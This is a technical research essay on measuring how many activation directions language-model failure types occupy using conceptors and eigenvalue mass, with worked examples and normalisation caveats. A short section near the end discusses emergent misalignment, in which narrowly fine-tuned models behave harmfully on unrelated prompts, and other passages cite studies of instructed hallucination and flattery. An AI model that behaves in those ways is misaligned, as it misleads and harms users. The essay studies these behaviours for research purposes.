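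Real activations could differ from this example if only their mean grew, because the mean adds at most one to the mass. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) found that in GPT-2 the spread around the mean also grows at every layer except the last. It is unknown whether the same holds in the three models of the May study, but it seems likely.

In Gemma-2-2B, the TweetEval AUCs correlate with the quota at 0.83 and with explained variance at 0.92, which implies a correlation of at least 0.54 between the quota and explained variance. Layers with a higher quota therefore tend to be those where the top ten directions hold a larger share of the energy. If total energy were constant, we would expect the reverse, because more energy in the top ten leaves less for the other 190. Growth in total energy would explain the positive correlation, but so could a more even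 spread of energy among the weak directions.

The appendices do not settle the question. They report no quota for neutral text, which appears only as a baseline for additive steering, or for activations rescaled to a common size. In the aperture sweep, the correlations stay high from α = 2 to α = 50, but the sweep cannot separate size from shape. Raising α from 2 to 50 has the same effect as multiplying the energy at every layer by 625, which does not change the relative growth from layer to layer. In the six-layer example, the layers would keep the same order at any aperture. Near the ceiling, the correlations stay stable almost automatically, because changing α only rescales the term α⁻² Σ 1/σ_j and rescaling does not affect r.

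The reported significance levels (p < 0.01 outside Clinical Depression) are also weak evidence. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so 26 layers provide far fewer than 26 independent observations, and any two quantities that rise in the early layers and then level off will correlate.

The layer profiles are the best argument against the idea that the quota depends only on vector length. If it did, and the vectors grew through the final layer, the quota would peak in the last layers for every concept, but for sentiment it peaks at layers 3 to 10. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found, in seven models, that vector length varies little between inputs at the same layer. The different profiles for sentiment and politics therefore suggest that the quota depends on the text, though it might depend on topic, wording or sentence length.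 The sentiment peak in Gemma-2-2B must also be small, because the average mass is 196.4 and no layer can exceed that by more than 3.6.

Comparing the quotas of one concept with the probes of another would be an easy test of whether the guide is specific to a concept, since it needs no further runs of the models. If the sentiment quotas matched the depression probes just as well, the guide would be tracking general properties of the layers. It could still be useful for choosing a layer, but average vector length might be enough for that and take even less computation, and the study does not compare the two.

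### Entropy and explained variance

Measures that ignore size suggest the opposite. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) use matrix-based entropy, the logarithm of effective rank. They compute it over the tokens of a single prompt (prompt entropy) or over one average vector per prompt (dataset entropy). Dataset entropy is closer to a conceptor computed from 200 sentences.

They tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layers were often around the middle. Prompt entropy also dips in the middle of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and dips more in larger Pythia models, but it stays high throughout BERT. Across Pythia's layers, most of their measures, including entropy, correlated inversely with task scores, so layers with less spread-out activations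 tended to do better. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) likewise found a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama3-8B's intermediate layers and its performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The better layers have more directions when measured by the quota but fewer when measured by entropy. The explained variance results on Gemma agree with the entropy results, since a high share in ten directions means concentrated energy and goes with higher AUCs. The experiments differ in models, tasks and token rules, so these results don't clearly contradict each other. But the quota is the only one of the three measures that depends on size, so the disagreement is what one would expect if size caused much of the quota's variation.

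Low entropy also needs careful interpretation, because a single token can cause it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the dip in entropy to the first token of the input, whose vector can become thousands of times longer than normal in the middle layers. The paper proves that the largest squared singular value of the token matrix is at least the squared length of this vector. When this vector is much longer than the others, nearly all the energy lies in one direction, so the entropy must fall. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy.

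They also removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama3-8B, and the entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The dip is therefore weak evidence of how many directions the other tokens use. Linear probes, tested on datasets including SST-2, still worked best in this region, 25 to 75 per cent of the way through the network.

A first token with an oversized vector might also explain why explained variance fails on Qwen. If each sentence's vector is an average over its tokens, the first token adds the same large component to all 200 vectors, and the ten strongest directions hold almost all the energy at every layer. A single strong direction has little effect on the eigenvalue mass. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found such tokens in Qwen2-7B, from the preceding generation. But this explanation is a guess, because the May study doesn't specify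 whether its quotas came from averaged vectors or from the last token.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) instead selects layers with high entropy for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Entropy peaked around layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 28 in Qwen3-4B. Llama's first layer also had high entropy, so the method considers only layers beyond the middle.

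## Applying the measure to failure types

Examples of a failure type have to come from the model's own mistakes, because a failure type describes what the model did with a text. The number of mistakes varies by type, and the mistakes are often tied to particular questions. By contrast, anyone can write 100 sentence pairs that differ in sentiment or political leaning, because those are properties of the text itself. No published study appears to have computed one conceptor per failure type and layer, so the procedure described here is a proposal. The nearest precedent is in robotics, where researchers computed one conceptor for a model's failures and another for its successes.

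### Successes and failures of robot policies

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, worked mainly with models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. For each task they ran the model 15 times, sorted the runs into successes and failures, and computed a conceptor for each class. Their main model, π0.5, produces a movement by refining random noise in ten steps. Each step supplied one activation vector with 1,024 numbers, an average over the tokens that encode the movement. They then combined the two conceptors into

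C_steer = C_success ∧ ¬C_failure,

which favours directions that successes use and failures do not, and partly filtered the activations through it during new runs. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten multi-step household tasks in simulation, the success rate rose from 0.43 to 0.76 with one matrix for all refinement steps and to 0.80 with a separate matrix for each step.

Reversing the roles gives C_failure ∧ ¬C_success, which would describe what is specific to failures. In Miao and colleagues' results, the conceptor similarity between success and failure at layer 11, averaged over the LIBERO tasks, fell from 0.955 at α = 0.1 to 0.882 at α = 1 and 0.670 at α = 10. At α = 10, the average quota of C_steer was 0.016 at layer 0 (about 16 directions), 0.059 at layer 5 (about 60), 0.092 at layer 11 (about 94) and 0.082 at layer 17 (about 84).

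Steering also worked best on average at layer 11, and Miao and colleagues use the quota to choose the layer. Results from four layers are weak evidence for that rule. Their best settings use layer 5 for six of the ten tasks, although using layer 11 for every task reduced performance only modestly.

They also found that steering helped more on tasks where the success and failure conceptors were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Differences in the base success rate could explain part of this correlation. If a model already succeeds in 93 per cent of runs, steering can add at most 7 percentage points, and 15 runs will contain about one failure. Vectors from a single failed run span few directions, which tends to lower the similarity between the two conceptors.

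Their most relevant claim is that failures share structure across tasks while successes do not. To test it, they applied conceptors from one task to another and compared the gain with a soft measure of containment,

tr(AB)/tr(A²),

where A is the source task's failure conceptor and B the target's. For exact projections this is the share of A's directions that lie inside B. With soft weights it can exceed 1. Containment correlated with the gain at 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, while the same measure for successes showed no clear correlation. The reported p-values match a calculation that treats all 90 and 42 ordered pairs as independent, although they come from only ten and seven tasks.

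These correlations suggest that steering transfers better where failures overlap, but they don't show that failures overlap more than successes do. The paper's description of its activation plots suggests the opposite, with successes in a tight common cluster and failures in task-specific regions. Comparing the average containment of the two classes would test this more directly. The transfer table also lists a gain of 0.80 for a task whose success rate without steering was 0.60, so the table's source and target labels are probably swapped.

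All of this treats failure as a single class, so a run in which the robot drops a mug counts the same as one in which it never reaches the mug. Comparing failure types would require separating them.

### A procedure

For a language model, the comparison could go as follows.

1. Label the failures from the outputs alone, and settle the list of types before computing anything from the activations.
2. Sample several answers to each question, and pair each failed answer with a correct answer to the same question.
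3. Keep one activation vector per answer, from the tokens that contain the answer itself.
4. At each layer, compute the average vector of a type's matched correct answers, and subtract it from both the failures and the correct answers.
5. Choose one aperture per layer and use it for every type.
6. Compute R and C for each type's failures and for their matched correct answers, with the same number of vectors in every set.
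7. Report the masses, the overlap between types, and the mass left after AND with NOT of the correct-answer conceptor.
8. Swap the labels "failed" and "correct" at random within pairs, repeat steps 4, 6 and 7 many times, and compare the real results with this distribution.

Pairing answers to the same question removes most differences in topic and wording. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) shows why this is needed. It trains classifiers to distinguish two kinds of failed problem and compares them with baselines that use no hidden states. With the original labels, the classifier using features derived from activations beat the baselines by the study's required margin in an 8-billion-parameter model but not in a 4-billion-parameter one. The analysis could not rule out that the wording of some questions revealed the label, by identifying either grading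 defects or some of the problems beyond the model's ability. A conceptor for such a failure type could easily describe a kind of question instead of a kind of failure.

Matching each failure with a correct answer to the same question excludes questions the model never answers correctly. A correct answer to a different question on the same topic and in the same format is a weaker control, but it keeps the hardest failures in the comparison.

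Topic-matched controls have already worked for concepts. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues compared sentences that express a sentiment or political leaning with neutral sentences on the same topics in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026). In all 40 settings they tried, the leading directions of the expressive sentences captured the contrast between a concept's two poles better than those of an equal number of neutral sentences.

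The sequel also shows why the choice of average in step 4 matters. The researchers took the 20 leading directions from some groups of texts, such as two kinds of product review, and measured how much of the difference between positive and negative texts in a new group lay within those directions. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, directions from only the positive texts captured 52.3 per cent of the difference and directions from only the negative texts captured 48.4 per cent when each set had its own mean subtracted. The figures were 78.1 and 80.2 per cent when both sets had a common centre. Subtracting a set's own mean removes its displacement from the other set, which is often a large part of the difference.

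Miao and colleagues subtracted each class's mean, so neither of their conceptors captures the difference between the average failure and the average success. Adding that difference to the activations, without a conceptor, raised average success by 0.10 on 26 of MetaWorld's tabletop tasks, while the contrastive conceptor raised it by 0.22.

The mean of the correct answers is a better centre for step 7 than the midpoint between correct answers and failures, because it leaves the displacement in the failure set only. Centring on the midpoint would put the two sets equally far from the origin on opposite sides, with the same extra energy along the line between them. Removing the correct-answer conceptor would then remove much of the displacement too.

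Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues set the aperture α in some of their experiments so that α⁻² = tr(R)/d, with R computed from the pooled data. A direction then gets a weight of one half when its energy equals the average over all d dimensions. For failure types, one could compute R at each layer from the failures of every type pooled with their controls. The energy needed for a weight of one half would then vary with the size of the activations from layer to layer but be the same for every type within a layer.

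Using one vector per answer also avoids treating tokens from the same answer as independent observations. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), a study of hallucinations in the small language model GPT-2, this error inflated effects by a factor of 4 to 16. Tokens from one answer resemble one another, so 100 of them provide far less evidence than 100 answers. The same applies to the robot data. Each MetaWorld run yields about 100 vectors, so 15 runs yield about 1,500 vectors but only 15 independent outcomes.

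### The mass left after removal

Suppose the failures and the correct answers share three eigenvectors, with the weights below at α = 1. The last column shows the result of removing the failure conceptor from itself, which is what we would get if the correct answers had the same spectrum as the failures.

| Direction | Failure | Correct | NOT correct | Failure AND NOT correct | Failure AND NOT failure |
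|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Mass | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The mass is 0.4 larger for failures than for correct answers, and all of the difference comes from the second direction. Removing the correct-answer conceptor from the failure conceptor leaves 0.67, most of it in that direction, as one would hope. But removing the failure conceptor from itself leaves 0.53, so most of the 0.67 would remain even if the two sets were identical. The 0.67 alone therefore doesn't show that almost half of the failure mass is specific to failures. The right comparison is with the label swaps in step 8.

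If σ is the failures' energy along a shared direction and τ the correct answers' energy, both in multiples of the threshold α⁻², the weight left is

σ/(1 + σ + στ).

This stays below 1/(1 + τ), which is 1 minus the correct answers' weight, however large σ becomes. If correct answers have weight 0.99 along a direction, at most 0.01 can remain there, even if failures have a hundred times as much energy along it. The removal therefore finds directions where failures have energy and correct answers have little or none, but it misses failures that put too much energy along a direction correct answers also use.

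At large apertures, the removal also deletes failure directions that the correct answers barely share. Suppose the failures have energy 9 along one direction and the correct answers have energy 9 along another, 80 degrees away. At α = 1, the failures have a mass of 0.90, and 0.72 remains after removal. At α = 10, their mass is 0.999, but only 0.04 remains, because the correct answers' small component along the failure direction is far above the threshold.

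The increase in mass from C_correct to C_correct ∨ C_failure, which Jaeger used to measure the room a new pattern takes, doesn't collapse in this way. In the 80-degree example, it is 0.89 at α = 1 and 1.00 at α = 10. The increase also needs the label swaps, because OR raises soft weights even when the two sets are identical. Both numbers are worth reporting, but at α = 10 the increase is probably the more informative one.

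With fewer vectors than dimensions, the removal needs careful programming. The pseudocode that Miao and colleagues published replaces the missing inverses with pseudoinverses, which turn a zero eigenvalue into zero instead of infinity. Suppose no vector in the first set uses a direction and the second set gives it weight b. The result should be zero there, but in exact arithmetic the pseudocode gives (1 − b)/b, which is 9 when b is 0.1. On MetaWorld, about 1,500 vectors have to cover two classes in 1,024 dimensions, so at least one class leaves some directions empty. The researchers report no numerical problems, and rounding may have changed what the code did in practice, but their contrastive quotas deserve some caution. An equivalent formula avoids inverting either correlation matrix:

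C_f ∧ ¬C_c = R_f[(I + α²R_c)R_f + α⁻²I]⁻¹,

where f stands for the failures and c for the correct answers. It gives zero wherever the failures have no energy.

### Displacement and spread

A failure type can differ from correct answers in two ways. Its activations can lie somewhere else on average, or they can vary along other directions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues derived a formula that separates these effects for two poles of a concept, and it applies unchanged to failed and correct answers. Let Σ_f and Σ_c be the covariance matrices of the two sets and δ the difference between their means. The conceptor of the pooled data, centred on their own mean, is the sum of three matrices:

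- the average of the two sets' own conceptors, each centred on its own mean and weighted by its share of the data;
- a matrix of rank 1 that comes from the displacement δ;
- a matrix that comes from differences in spread, and that vanishes only when Σ_f = Σ_c.

The average conceptor, the displacement term and the spread term have no negative eigenvalues, so the pooled mass splits into three parts. In the three-direction example, suppose the weights describe the centred sets, there are equally many failures and correct answers, and the means lie two units apart along the second direction. The average conceptor has a mass of 1.30, the displacement adds 0.25 and the difference in spread adds 0.06, for a total of 1.61. The spread part is small even though the failures have nine times as much energy as the correct answers along the second direction.

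The sequel's experiments tested how much each of the two additions, displacement and spread, helped to reconstruct the contrast in a new group of texts, and the balance varied by concept. At the middle layers of five language models, displacement helped more for sentiment in four models, and spread helped more for political stance in all five. In Gemma-2-2B, adding spread lowered the error for political stance from 0.209 to 0.179, while displacement lowered it only to 0.207. Failure types might differ in the same way. An answer that contradicts its source could shift the activations in a consistent direction, while invented facts could scatter them, and a single figure for mass would not show the difference.

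In the same experiments, sentiment and depression shared more of their 20 leading directions with each other than either shared with politics, in all 168 combinations of model and layer. The amount of overlap varied between models, with the average for sentiment and politics ranging from 0.035 in OLMo-3-7B to 0.169 in Qwen-2.5-3B. An ordering of failure types that held across several models would therefore be more convincing than any particular overlap value.

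### Hallucination types in GPT-2

Korun's study is one of the few to compare hallucination types inside a model. It classifies them by where the output lands among clusters of token vectors. A follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), summarises the scheme. In center-drift, the output drifts towards the middle of the space because the context is weak. In wrong-well convergence, the model settles in a cluster that is coherent but wrong for the context. A coverage gap arises when a question requires a combination of meanings that no cluster supports.

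For the first test, Korun wrote prompts meant to trigger each type in GPT-2 and repeated the generation 20 times. Coverage gaps were the most clearly distinguishable type, based on the length of their vectors. The difference in length had the same sign in 19 of 20 runs for contextual activations and in all 20 for static embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Measurements using all dimensions did not separate center-drift from wrong-well convergence.

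The eigenvalue mass grows with vector length, so a conceptor computed on raw activations would probably distinguish coverage gaps without adding much to what Korun found. Repeating the calculation on vectors rescaled to equal length would show whether coverage gaps also span a different number of directions.

A conceptor could add more for the two types that did not separate, center-drift and wrong-well convergence. If center-drift leads different prompts towards one common region, its vectors should lie mostly in a few directions. Wrong-well convergence could lead each prompt to a different wrong cluster, so its vectors would fill more directions even if their average length were the same. The two conceptors would then differ in mass. However, Korun's labels come from the type of prompt, so the difference could also arise because the prompts for one type are more varied.

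The follow-up paper says the failure types differ in their commitment to a cluster, measured after whitening. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and a few strong directions don't dominate. One could also whiten with the covariance of the correct answers. A failure type's energy along each direction would then be measured relative to that of the correct answers, and a conceptor would count the directions that failures use unusually strongly, including those the AND NOT operation misses. This requires more correct answers than dimensions, or an extra constant in the covariance, because otherwise some directions have zero variance and cannot be rescaled.

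### Spectra of hallucinated answers

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* reports that hallucinations are associated with larger values of the hidden score, the log-determinant measure of how widely a single response's token vectors spread, and interprets this as a more diffuse representation. The logarithm makes the score very sensitive to weak directions, because an eigenvalue close to zero can lower it without limit, whereas the same eigenvalue adds almost nothing to a conceptor-based measure.

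A diffuse response also doesn't imply a diffuse failure type. Each invented answer could spread its tokens over 30 directions, but if all the answers used the same 30, the mass of the whole set would be at most 30. Comparing the mass within answers with the mass across answers would distinguish this case from one in which each answer uses different directions.

The layer at which types diverge may also matter. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tokens of a text as the nodes of a graph, with attention as the links between them. It computes the Fiedler value, an eigenvalue that is larger when the graph is harder to split in two. Factual statements and semantic hallucinations differed little in early layers, but in later layers the hallucinations had higher values. The effects at the final layer were modest (0.3 to 0.6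 standard deviations) but consistent across models. Attention links determine which tokens exchange information but not which directions the activations use, so computing conceptors at the same layers would test whether the activations also diverge in the later ones.

For models that describe images, *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) plots the eigenvalues of a hallucination covariance matrix in LLaVA-7B, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. All three models have a few large eigenvalues followed by a long, smooth tail. The paper concludes that hallucination is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace and that the tail resembles noise.

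The shape of the spectrum alone is weak evidence that hallucinations use fewer directions. In the robot models, the spectra of successes and failures both fell off steeply, so having a few dominant directions is not specific to failure. Comparing conceptors for hallucinated and truthful descriptions of the same images, at the same aperture, would show whether hallucinations use fewer directions.

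The filter differs from a conceptor, which assumes noise of equal energy in every direction. If H is the covariance of the hallucinations and S that of the truthful signal, the textbook Wiener filter that treats hallucination as noise is

S(S + H)⁻¹.

It compares the two energies in each direction and needs no aperture. The post *a conceptor by any other name* describes allowing for unequal noise as "an obvious enhancement" of the conceptor. The three-direction example, with the correct answers as signal and the failures as noise, shows how much difference this makes.

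| Direction | Failure energy | Correct energy | Wiener filter | NOT failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The Wiener filter suppresses the second direction most, where failures have nine times the energy of correct answers. The negated failure conceptor suppresses the first direction most, although correct answers have just as much energy there as failures. Blocking every direction in which a failure type has energy would therefore damage correct answers. The Wiener filter avoids most of this damage, but its weights depend only on the ratio of failure energy to correct-answer energy, so it treats a faint direction and a strong one alike if their ratios are equal. Counting directions requires information about their strength, which a conceptor retains.

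### Kinds of misalignment

Failure types also include harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. A draft post on the forum LessWrong, *geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, extracts steering vectors from six such models and finds several independent directions instead of a shared core. The angle between clusters of medical vectors is 100.2 degrees, which gives a squared cosine of 0.03. These findings seem to conflict with *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which reports an overlap of 0.513 between persona subspaces from unrelated domains.

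Both results could be right, because two steering vectors can be at right angles and still lie in the same four-dimensional subspace. The angle compares one average displacement per model, while the overlap compares several directions. Conceptors for each kind of misalignment, computed in a single model from matched prompts, would include both the displacements and the directions around them, so they could show whether the kinds of misalignment share a subspace but shift the activations in different directions within it.

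## What changes the eigenvalue mass besides the failure type

Two failure types can have different eigenvalue masses for reasons unrelated to the failures. The mass also depends on how many activation vectors go into R, how large their norms are, which tokens they come from and how varied the prompts are. Any of these can change the mass more than a plausible difference between failure types would. Most can be corrected without running the model again, but a shortage of failures cannot.

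### Sample size

Suppose a set consists of N activation vectors at right angles to one another, each with squared length L. R then has N nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to L/N, because each direction gets its energy from one vector out of N. Adding up the N weights gives

m = LN/(L + Nα⁻²).

With L = 1,000 and α = 1, the eigenvalue mass is 38 for 40 vectors, 286 for 400 and 500 for 1,000. If a model contradicted its source 40 times and invented facts 1,000 times, contradiction would look like a much more compact failure type than invention, even though both sets of vectors have the same structure.

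Overlap between real activation vectors slows the growth in mass but doesn't stop it. The weight σ/(σ + α⁻²) is a concave function of the energy σ, and the R of a full set is the average of the R matrices obtained by leaving out one vector at a time. The mass of a set is therefore never below the average mass of its smaller subsets.

For random samples, the theory of ridge regression gives a good approximation. If the energies in an unlimited sample would be σ_1, …, σ_d, then N vectors have a mass of about

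m ≈ Σ σ_j/(σ_j + κ), with κ = α⁻²/(1 − m/N).

A small sample therefore acts like a narrower aperture, because it raises the threshold from α⁻² to κ. The table applies this to two invented failure types at α = 1. Both have a total energy of 1,000, spread evenly over 100 directions in one and over 1,000 directions in the other.

| Vectors per type | Mass, 100 directions | Mass, 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
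| 40 | 37.6 | 38.4 |
| 400 | 88.6 | 259.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 382.0 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 500.0 |

Comparing 400 vectors of the compact type with 40 of the diffuse type would reverse the true order of their masses. To prevent this, one can draw many random subsets of n vectors from each of the other types, where n is the size of the rarest type, and average the masses within each type. Repeating this for smaller values of n gives a curve of mass against sample size for each type.

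Comparing equal subsamples is fair but may not be informative. With 40 vectors each, the two invented types differ by only two per cent, although one would have more than five times the mass of the other in an unlimited sample. If a curve still rises almost one for one with n, the mass mostly reflects the number of vectors. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, for example, obtained masses close to 200 from 200 sentences. A smaller aperture barely helps here, since the two masses would be 7.5 and 7.9 at α = 0.1, so only more failures would separate the types.

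Other measures of dimension also depend on the number of samples. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) argues that all existing ones do, and shows that the participation ratio is highly biased when there are few samples. The paper derives a corrected estimator and reports that it does not change with sample size, including on activations from a language model. This estimator corrects the participation ratio, not the mass, but it would make a good second measure for a rare failure type.

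### Scale and depth

Larger activation norms act like a wider aperture, so norm growth with depth can raise the mass by itself. In the orthogonal example with 400 vectors, increasing L from 1,000 to 40,000 raises the mass from 286 to 396. This 40-fold increase in L is roughly the growth in energy that Dhor and Chen's measurements imply across the layers of Gemma-2-2B.

Models also differ in the scale of their activations. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) computed centred conceptors from three models' answers to questions, given under instructions to behave in a certain way, such as hallucinating or flattering the user. At α = 0.05, the strongest direction for hallucination had a weight of 0.066 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.055 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0014 in Llama-3.1-8B. These weights correspond to energies of about 28, 23 and 0.6, so the same instructions and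 questions produced nearly fifty times as much energy in Qwen2.5-1.5B as in Llama-3.1-8B.

They also varied the aperture from 0.025 to 2. Their results imply that at an aperture of 1, all 14 Qwen conceptors (seven behaviours in each of two models) had at least one direction with a weight above one half, but none of the seven Llama conceptors did. Comparing masses across these models at one aperture would therefore mostly compare the sizes of their activations.

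The usual solution is to normalise each layer, and the different ways of doing so discard different information:

- Dividing all activations at a layer by one number, such as their root-mean-square length over every failure type and its controls, removes differences in size between layers. Differences between types within a layer remain.
- Dividing each type by its own root-mean-square length also removes differences in average size between types.
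- Scaling every vector to length one removes differences between individual answers as well, including the differences in length by which Korun distinguished coverage gaps in GPT-2.

Vector length could be a sign of failure, so the average squared length for each failure type should be reported with any normalised mass. Dividing by one number per layer is the safest way to normalise when comparing failure types, because it discards the least information.

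Normalising by total energy also makes the mass sensitive to one dominant direction. Suppose 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional layer have energy 1 each. If the threshold equals the average energy per dimension, it is 0.1 and the mass is 90.9. Adding one more direction with energy 9,900 raises the threshold to 10 and lowers the mass to 10.1, although the other 100 directions have not changed. With α fixed at 1, the mass would have risen only from 50.0 to 51.0. Very strong directions therefore need to be checked before the threshold is set.

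No single aperture is correct, so a sweep of apertures is more informative than one value. For example, if one failure type has ten directions with energy 10 each and another has a hundred directions with energy 0.5 each, their masses at α = 1 are 9.1 and 33.3. At α = 0.1 the masses are 0.91 and 0.50, because at that aperture the mass mainly measures total energy. If the order changes during the sweep, the types' spectra differ in shape, and neither type uses more directions in every sense.

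### The mean and a few large coordinates

If the activations are not centred, the dominant direction is often their mean. At a fixed aperture, the mean adds at most one to the eigenvalue mass, but that can be a large share of a small mass. Razdan and Balamurugan's centred conceptor for hallucination in Llama has a mass below 0.15, because 100 centred vectors span at most 99 directions and the largest eigenvalue is 0.0014. Without centring, the mean alone could add more than 0.15.

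The eigenvalue mass is worth computing both with and without centring. If the two values differ by more than one at the same aperture, something besides the centring must have changed. The gap can be larger with a normalised threshold, because the energy of the mean raises the threshold for every other direction.

A few coordinates can also dominate the eigenvalue mass. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) adds that they stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers, and that replacing them with their averages does little harm to the model, but setting them to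 zero severely damages it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a sufficiently extreme value in a single coordinate of one feed-forward network's input triggers them.

Centring removes a massive value that is the same in every activation vector. But averaging over tokens can make a constant value vary with answer length. A value of 1,000 at one token contributes 50 to an average over 20 tokens and 20 to an average over 50, so answers of different lengths would lie far apart along that coordinate even if they were otherwise alike. Leaving the tokens with massive values out of the average prevents this. Another option is to drop the affected coordinates, which at a fixed aperture lowers the mass by no more than the number of coordinates dropped.

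Large coordinates can also inflate the overlap between subspaces, as Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Everyone Was Right*. They recorded activation vectors for 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occur as both nouns and verbs. They averaged the vectors for each word separately by noun and verb use, then split each average into a part that belongs to the word, a part that belongs to all nouns or all verbs, and a remainder specific to the combination. They measured overlap as the share of the word parts' squared length that lies along the direction separating nouns from verbs.

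In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, dividing each activation coordinate by its standard deviation reduced this overlap from 0.0234 to 0.0055. In a model of similar size trained on text suitable for children, the overlap fell only from 0.0036 to 0.0035. The relative size of the remainder changed little in either model. The effect of standardising therefore depends on the model and the measure.

Standardised coordinates have drawbacks too. The count now depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the space would change it, and low-variance coordinates that contain mostly noise get the same variance as the others. The data also need centring, because a nearly constant coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 5 would otherwise still have a mean of 200 after dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviations should be calculated from all failure types together, since calculating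 them separately for each type would hide differences between the types. Standardised results therefore work better as a check on the raw results than as a replacement.

### Tokens and prompts

Taking many tokens from each answer makes a sample look larger than it is. Duplicating every vector 100 times multiplies N by 100 but leaves R, and therefore the mass, unchanged, because R is an average. In the orthogonal example, 4,000 vectors have a mass of 38 if they are 100 copies from each of 40 answers, and 286 if they are ten copies from each of 400 answers. Equalising the number of tokens would therefore not correct for a difference in the number of answers.

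Variation among the tokens in an answer raises the mass, and raises it more for failure types with longer answers. Longer answers also get more weight in R if every token counts equally. Both problems disappear if each answer supplies one vector, or the same number of tokens chosen by the same rule. Treating tokens as independent also exaggerates statistical significance, as in Korun's GPT-2 study.

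Even whole answers may not be independent. Razdan and Balamurugan had 100 vectors per behaviour, but these came from 20 questions, each asked under five instructions. When they tested a conceptor on new data, they held out all the answers to a question together. They also computed confidence intervals for the models' scores by resampling questions instead of answers. The question or prompt is likewise the natural unit for drawing subsets of failure types.

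The usual bootstrap, which resamples with replacement, is a poor way to estimate the uncertainty of the mass. A bootstrap sample of 400 questions repeats some and leaves out about 37 per cent of the originals. In the orthogonal example with one answer per question, this lowers the mass from 286 to an average of about 195, so the bootstrap distribution lies far below the original value. Random subsets drawn without replacement avoid the duplicates, but their masses are comparable only with those of other subsets of the same size.

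The tokens must also come from the same position in each group. Razdan and Balamurugan compared seven behaviours with six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, using the ratio tr(C²)/tr(C), which is higher when more of the mass lies in directions with large eigenvalues. The tasks scored higher in all three models when both groups used the last prompt token, and also when both used averages over generated tokens. The order reversed in all three models when the tasks used generated tokens and the behaviours used the last prompt token. The ratio and the eigenvalue mass are different measures computed from the same eigenvalues, so mismatched tokens could change the order of the masses too.

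### Topic and length

A failure type that arises on many topics tends to have a larger mass than one that arises on few. If a set covers K topics, its covariance matrix is the sum of the average covariance within topics and the covariance of the topic means, which has rank at most K − 1. If invented facts came from 50 topics and contradictions from five, the topic means alone could add as many as 49 directions to the invented-fact set and four to the contradiction set.

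A question's topic can affect the measurement more than whether the answer is wrong. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tested Llama-3.1-8B on ready-made answers to questions about multiplication, history and counting words, with wrong answers made by changing the correct number. For the largest errors, the hidden score distinguished wrong from right answers with an AUC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. When the three topics were pooled, the AUC was only 0.57, because the score varied more between topics than between right and wrong answers.

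The researchers then compared each answer with six copies in which the number was higher or lower by 1, 2 or 5. They subtracted the copies' average score from the answer's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method controls for both the question and the wording, but it relies on artificial errors, and a model's own mistakes rarely differ from the correct answer in only one number.

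For the mass, matched correct answers can serve the same purpose, as long as every failure type has the same number of questions from each topic. Keeping the failures and correct answers separate and comparing their masses is better than subtracting each matched answer from its failure, because subtraction changes what the mass measures. The difference vectors lose what the two answers share, but they also contain the variation of the correct answers. When Razdan and Balamurugan subtracted answers that showed the opposite behaviour, the resulting conceptors spread their mass over more directions than the original ones in all 21 combinations of model and behaviour.

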